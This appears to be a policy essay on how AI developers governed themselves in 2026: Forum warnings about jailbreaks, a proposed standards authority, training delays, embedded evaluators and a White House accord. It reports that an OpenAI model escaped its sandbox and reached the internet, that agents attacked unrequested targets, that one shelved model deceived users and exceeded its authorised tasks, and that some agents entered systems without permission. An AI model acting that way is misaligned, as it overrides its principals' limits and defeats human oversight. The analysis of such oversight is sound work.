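The Frontier Model Forum's most useful product may be a March 2025 agreement that lets members warn one another. The agreement covers attempts to steal or tamper with models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws such as jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on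 another's, so a warning can let the second company fix the flaw before anyone exploits it.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share only what they choose to, and the Forum gave no figures on how often they share. In the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether or how the Forum enforces it. The participant thought a private channel could still help, because companies' lawyers might approve sharing sensitive safety research with other developers but not with the public.

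OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April. Adversarial distillation means training a model on the output of a rival's stronger one, in breach of the rival's terms of service. Meserole called it a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation is also a commercial problem for the three companies, so their cooperation against it doesn't show that they would share information when doing so would lose them business.

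Some observers saw the Forum as a lobby from the start. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, quoted Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who wrote a book on lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to depend on the companies' knowledge, and thought lawmakers were responsible for resisting undue influence. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress he wouldn't advocate specific measures. Yet he urged policymakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new institutions, and said that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without action on distillation. His advice may be good, but it also suits the companies that fund the Forum.

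### From a supervised body to a private one

The Forum doesn't decide whether a model is safe to release. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models and slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would resemble FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is the private body that oversees American brokers.

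Under the proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Independent technical experts would hold most board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The rules would apply to every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

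The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a day, according to TechCentral. Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. In June he had argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

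Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted government oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

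The planners tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They expect it to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. No launch had been reported by early December. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He intends to spend more time on policy, according to The National.

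The other large developers' positions are less clear. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the July version, but reports don't name Musk's company or Microsoft among the planners of the private version. The planners expected to leave Meta out of the first assessments, which would be a serious gap because Meta itself rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high-risk without safeguards.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

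American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. The chemical industry's association never expelled a member, and an expelled company could still have made chemicals.

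| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Almost every broker that serves the public, by law | Volunteers at first, later every developer of frontier models for the American market | Companies that choose to |
| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Backing from Washington and seats on the board | None |
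| Penalty for failing | Fines, suspension or expulsion | None at first, later exclusion from the American market | Undecided |

FINRA's predecessor began in 1939 as a voluntary association. Its members could refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other, which made staying out expensive. Some brokers stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC had to regulate them directly. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. The AI authority would start with a weaker inducement to join, mainly the prestige that Hassabis expects developers to gain from being tested.

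A government supervisor also protects companies from the self-regulator. A broker can appeal to the SEC if FINRA rejects its application. Two Texas firms had no such appeal in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to the firms, which weren't members, and gave the firms no reasons and no hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law because the SEC had no power to review the decision. If the AI authority refused to certify a rival's model, the rival would likewise have no regulator to appeal to.

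But government supervision brings political risks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. The US government had shut off Fable 5, an Anthropic model, about a month before Hassabis made his proposal, and critics feared that the body he proposed would give officials an easier way to do so again. This risk justifies making the supervisor independent of the president, but not abandoning supervision. Congress could give the job to an agency with limited powers and let companies appeal to the courts.

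FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. A body that tests models only before release could similarly miss a dangerous model that a company uses internally.

### The cartel charge

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but, in remarks quoted by CNA, questioned "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with these companies, and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that SaferAI assessed. It therefore has its own reasons to dislike strict standards, though Gomez may still be right about the American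 developers' motives.

Safety standards can raise prices or limit supply as a cartel does, even if no one intends it. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 10% from one that earns $200 million. Hassabis's exemption would spare start-ups this cost, but they could lose customers if banks and governments came to buy only certified models. Letting exempt companies volunteer for testing at a reduced price would address much of this problem.

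American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally accept private standards that have a technical basis and were set through a fair procedure, but they are suspicious when competitors control the vote. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court ruled against them. If three companies that sell closed models ran a body that failed open-weight ones, they would risk a similar lawsuit, even if the open-weight models were dangerous. The independent majority that Hassabis wanted on the board would therefore help the authority in court as well as with the public.

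Even exchanging warnings raises legal doubts. The Forum says it has built antitrust compliance into its sharing system, yet Meserole still asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share. A private agreement to delay releases would be much riskier, because cartels also hold back supply and a court might not accept safety as a justification. A government-ordered delay would carry far less legal risk. When the authority lost federal oversight, it also lost legal cover for slowing the industry, which was perhaps the most valuable thing Hassabis wanted it to do.

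### Who should be inside

A small group can agree on stricter rules than a large one, and companies that refuse those rules may look less careful. But if the planners leave Meta out, people can't judge its safety from its absence as they could from a refusal. The planners also lose a chance to influence Meta. It had to show its safety work to join the Forum, but a group that doesn't intend to admit Meta can't set such a condition.

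Who should belong to an industry body also depends on what the body does. Excluding careless developers makes a safety certificate more valuable, but warnings are more useful when those developers receive them too. Suppose a Forum member discovers a prompt that makes several companies' models, including xAI's Grok, explain how to produce a nerve agent. Keeping the discovery from xAI would leave the public exposed and hardly punish the company. The Forum's agreement restricts this kind of information to members, although in February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers. It has reason to be selective, because details of how a model gained a dangerous ability could help a careless rival reproduce that ability, but warnings about flaws could go to every developer able to fix them.

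The nuclear institute avoided this problem because every operator joined. AI developers that are left out can form their own groups. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for defending computer systems. Nvidia warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier models would concentrate power in "a few closed providers", according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI*. The alliance's 27 founding members included Microsoft and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. xAI's absence from the Forum therefore doesn't reflect a general dislike of industry bodies.

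The alliance can cite Hugging Face's response to an attack by OpenAI's agent. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contain the attack. But the same lack of safeguards would also help an attacker. A standards body could overlook the benefit to defenders if all its members were closed developers, or the danger if they were all open developers. If each group wrote its own safety standard, a developer could choose the easier one.

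## The delays and slowdown promises of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held models back, and their chief executives urged the rest of the industry to slow down too. The companies had no private agreement to delay their models; such an agreement between rivals could break American antitrust law. A company that holds back a model may lose sales and part of its lead, so a delay is better evidence of its priorities than signing a commitment is. The delays are weaker evidence that commitments work, because no published promise seems to have required any of them.

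### Anthropic restricts Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, saying the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made it too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the company.

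Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the newsletter Tech Trenches that is otherwise scathing about Anthropic. If Amodei is right, this delay probably set Anthropic back more than any of its other delays that year, though only Anthropic knows how large its lead was.

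Anyone could see that the model wasn't on general sale. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found a large jump in its hacking ability, so the danger was not just a marketing claim. Anthropic's motive is harder to check, because a company short of computing power might also limit a new model to a few customers. Freedom Bunker reports that, despite the restriction, a group on the chat service Discord got into the model on the first day.

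Anthropic's safety policy probably didn't require the restriction, because its main thresholds don't cover hacking. The company has said it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and it seems to have done so here.

### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI slowed down after failures of its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates an OpenAI training delay to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. This may be the same pause or a later one. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president,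 Greg Brockman, said the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

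The decision cost OpenAI at least a few weeks of sales, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. But few customers want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, so the model might have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Chemical companies, too, seem to have kept their promises best where breaking them would have hurt the companies themselves.

Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not released the model, but the company had both set the standard and run the tests. The standard was probably internal, because a model can be deceptive without crossing any of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's published framework.

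### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. He said Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

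Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of teams that had worked on capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

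Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. But Anthropic kept selling new products in the meantime, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more powerful models on 9 November, so any lost sales from the training delay will come later. The pause in general releases could cost it money sooner.

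Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company did postpone something.

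The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a new model might help Anthropic's engineers find out why older models cheat on tests. If the resulting fix might make later models both more honest and more capable, Anthropic would have to decide whether the work was exempt.

Anthropic's policy requires a delay when the company has a clear lead or when all its rivals are careful. Amodei cited neither situation. He said the company had recently decided to hold itself to a higher standard. In September he had argued that developers must slow down, but he hadn't said by how much or when.

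### Promises to slow down with others

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it expected to slow or pause its development if other developers verifiably did so. Tech Trenches calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection is strong if the condition covers every rival, since one refusal would then free Anthropic from the promise. The condition would be much easier to meet if it covered only the two or three developers closest to Anthropic.

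Anthropic would still have to judge whether its rivals had really slowed down. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence, so getting them to agree to a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier than persuading one to pause alone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a common, measurable limit until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026)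 add that developers could game it. They still think the limit would help, though less than other ways of slowing down.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

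On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access close to an employee's, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents.
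- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and work out how to check that each side complies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. This was a real change from June, when everything had depended on other companies. But evaluators alone don't slow a company down, and the steps that would slow the whole industry still needed rivals and governments to agree.

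Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to let independent evaluators in as well. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support for the plan, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In posts on 14 September, Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported that he thought developers should first do what they could themselves and needed government help mainly with international coordination. A few days earlier, he had told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, but that some might not agree, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

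### How much the evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could settle many of the doubts about Anthropic's delay. Someone with an employee's access could see when a training run starts, what the company's computers are doing during the delay and whether researchers use a new model too early. Without such evaluators, rivals also have little way of knowing whether the conditions of a promise have been met.

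Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have access to Anthropic's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

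The access so far appears to fall short of the promise. thezvi writes that both Anthropic and OpenAI are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. thezvi's *AI #197* says only that OpenAI is allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluation. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

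Partial access is still much better than none. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which the company was unlikely to have publicized by choice just before selling shares. But evaluators who can only report what they find can't stop a training run, and the company that gives them access can make their work harder. Panellists on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* also worried that METR is almost the only evaluator people trust and that none of these arrangements will last without legislation.

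### How much time the delay buys

A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the length of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models while they wait, and can presumably use what they learn when pretraining begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

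The 14-day wait does more, if Anthropic applies it to every new frontier model while AI is taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
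| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

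These estimates are very uncertain, and they all come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait, the low end of the range Amodei wants Congress to require, would gain about four months. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

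Some critics think the promise is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits would delay that point by a total of 84 days, assuming all research stops during each one.

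But Amodei said that Anthropic wanted the six-week training delay mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and the number of days is a poor measure of either. If the company uses the time well, its model will be harder to steal and less likely to escape control, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. That would lower Anthropic's own term in the formula for total risk without any help from its rivals. Nobody has published an estimate of this benefit, which would be much harder to calculate than the two to three days.

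### Companies and governments that didn't slow down

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, leads an index of coding agents. These releases are weak evidence that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay, because Google must have started training the models well before the delay, and Anthropic released two models of its own in the same period. A bigger or earlier training run at Google would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't see when its training runs begin. Hassabis had backed Amodei's plan in September, but his support didn't commit Google to a delay.

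Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of AI improving itself. If so, Google runs the same kind of risk that Anthropic wants to limit with its 14-day wait. Anthropic's wait does not reduce the risk at Google, and if Google takes the lead, the most advanced models will belong to a company that has announced no such wait.

Other companies were openly sceptical. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told developers to police themselves without seeking permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the competing companies and so has an interest in rapid growth, had warned in July against blanket restrictions on open frontier models. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Congress, he mostly said he didn't know or couldn't recall, according to reports that thezvi relays.

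President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believed AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Yet on 29 September Trump signed the White House accord, which, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluation for the whole industry. The administration had apparently objected more to slowing down than to giving outsiders access.

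The Chinese response was hostile too. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Chinese officials had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips while asking for its cooperation. The two governments did take steps that month towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less trust than a joint slowdown.

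An American slowdown might slow Chinese developers as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American developers, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow so closely. They train on the output of American models and reuse methods that American developers have already tested. If American developers all held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from. This effect wouldn't help Anthropic much if it slowed down alone, because Chinese developers could follow OpenAI and Google instead.

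### Whether one company's example moves others

The timing of Anthropic's announcements has made critics suspicious. The company was preparing to sell shares in September, and some readers saw Amodei's first essay as marketing. Anthropic disclosed the training delay as a business risk in its prospectus on 26 October, then presented it as an act of responsibility once the shares were trading. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay.

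The charge that Anthropic invented the delay to sell shares is weak, because the company warned investors before the sale that the delay might cost them money. The second essay also came too late to raise the price the company received. The rise in the share price is poor evidence either way. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Still, investors showed no sign of regarding the six-week delay as a serious loss.

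Amodei argues that one company's restraint is not futile because it can change what its rivals do. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi accepts that this usually has good effects but points out that candidates may tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to be careful.

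OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the best recent evidence for Amodei's view, because it closely matched Anthropic's and came soon after it. The delays are weaker evidence, because OpenAI paused training in August, before either of Amodei's essays, so it can't have been copying them. Both companies were responding to the same alarming events that summer. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. They agree with Amodei in principle, but the essay doesn't commit OpenAI to another delay.

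A company that wants its rivals to follow could make the offer more explicit. Irving suggests that one developer stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if the others don't respond. If they refuse, the company loses a limited amount of time instead of its place at the frontier. Anthropic's delay is also temporary and also moves staff to safety work. But Amodei tied any extension to Anthropic's own progress on safety and security, so a rival that slowed down in December would have no assurance that Anthropic would wait longer in return.

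## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord, subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is 308 words long. It does not call for a slowdown, although Amodei had urged the industry to slow down seventeen days before he signed it.

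Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he got the idea from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg circulated the draft before a White House lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support among the guests.

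### The four layers

The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits". In the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

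Much of the accord repeated earlier commitments. All six companies had already published safety frameworks, and four of them had promised in July 2023 to red-team their models for biological and hacking dangers. The companies intended those promises to last until regulations covered the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Congress has not passed such regulations. The part about unintended hacking is newer, and the signatories had reason to include it. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

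Outsiders are more likely to notice a breach of this first promise than of the others, because an intrusion has a victim, though the victim may not realise what happened. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Anthropic didn't detect them until late September. A company could also argue that a single intrusion doesn't break the promise, since it promised "robust" controls rather than perfect ones.

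The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems it finds, much like a bank's internal audit department. Most signatories already had safety teams, but people who build safeguards are badly placed to judge them. xAI probably had the most to do, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A company can also set up such a team and ignore it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. The public learned of this because the newspaper saw company emails, and a breach of the second promise would probably become public in the same way.

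In the third layer, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. This is probably the most demanding layer for the signatories. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company chooses its own. It also does not require anyone to publish the results. Outsiders might notice if a company hired no auditor, but not if it failed to fix serious faults that its auditor had found.

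A deeper weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If the company designs its biology filter to stop only the crudest requests, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety in 2024. METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stated in their early policies that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, so the accord commits those companies to something they had only planned to explore. Anyone can check whether a listed company has such a committee, but its independence is harder to judge. For example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its directors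 depend on him for their seats.

No layer sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The Seoul commitments required such a level, though they let each company choose it.

### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

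| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
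| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors that checks whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't, but they don't guarantee that the auditor will have done any work. A company could hire one on 30 December and hold its board meeting in mid-January, before it had an audit report or even the standards for judging one. The White House statement quoted by CNA (2026) also refers to controls in "critical areas", and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these areas.

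Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This is an odd choice because xAI signed the accord but wasn't a Forum member as of July, and Microsoft and Amazon are members that didn't sign.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it, and no report gives a reason. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing, including the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir.

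Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment, which suggests that he didn't count Microsoft or Amazon as major labs. That might explain their absence, but Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, did sign. Microsoft and Amazon don't seem to object to safety pledges in general, because both signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Those promises still stand, but the two companies have not promised to admit an outside auditor and answer to a board committee.

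Among the companies' own models, the gap matters most for Amazon's Ergo, because Amazon publishes its weights. An auditor who examined Amazon's controls before a release might find a dangerous ability, but can't help once the weights are public. Amazon and Microsoft both have published frameworks, and either could hire an auditor without signing anything.

Both companies also sell other developers' models through their cloud services. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, mentions an earlier federal inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The accord still covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on these services, because each signatory promised to monitor its own models during deployment. It may be less clear who has to act if a cloud company's records show misuse that the developer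 can't see.

Cloud companies could do more to reduce catastrophic risk by refusing to rent computing power to careless developers, including some that will never sign a pledge. But none of the four layers covers customers who rent computing power, so signing would not have committed Microsoft or Amazon to do this.

Chinese developers did not join the accord either, and no report suggests that anyone asked them. Their absence leaves a larger gap, since the best open-weight model is Chinese. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argues that an American slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That argument may count against a pause, but it has little force against the accord. An audit costs a frontier developer very little, so it is unlikely to drive many customers or engineers from a signatory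 to a Chinese rival or to Microsoft.

There is no public sign that staying out damaged Microsoft's or Amazon's reputation. Their absence made headlines, but no report describes a customer, investor or employee leaving because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which came under the most scrutiny that autumn, had both signed.

### Why Meta and xAI signed this one

Meta and xAI both signed this accord, although Meta had refused the European code and xAI had stayed out of the 2023 White House commitments. Meta's decision is easy to understand because Zuckerberg wrote the text. He told reporters that he had wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which implies that he kept the terms mild so that everyone could accept them.

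The accord's contents support that reading. The European code gives a regulator an unredacted copy of each company's framework, but the accord gives nobody outside the company a right to see anything. Of the steps Amodei had proposed earlier that month, the accord includes only something like outside evaluation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

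Wide membership can justify a less strict accord. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that five developers each run a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe and a sixth, more careless one runs a 6% risk. The total risk is 15.0%. If the first five sign a strict accord that halves their risk and the sixth refuses, the total falls to 10.6%. If all six sign a mild accord that cuts each developer's risk by a tenth, the total falls only to 13.6%. To match the strict accord, the mild one would have to cut every developer's risk by about 31%, which seems a lot to expect from audits of controls that the companies design themselves.

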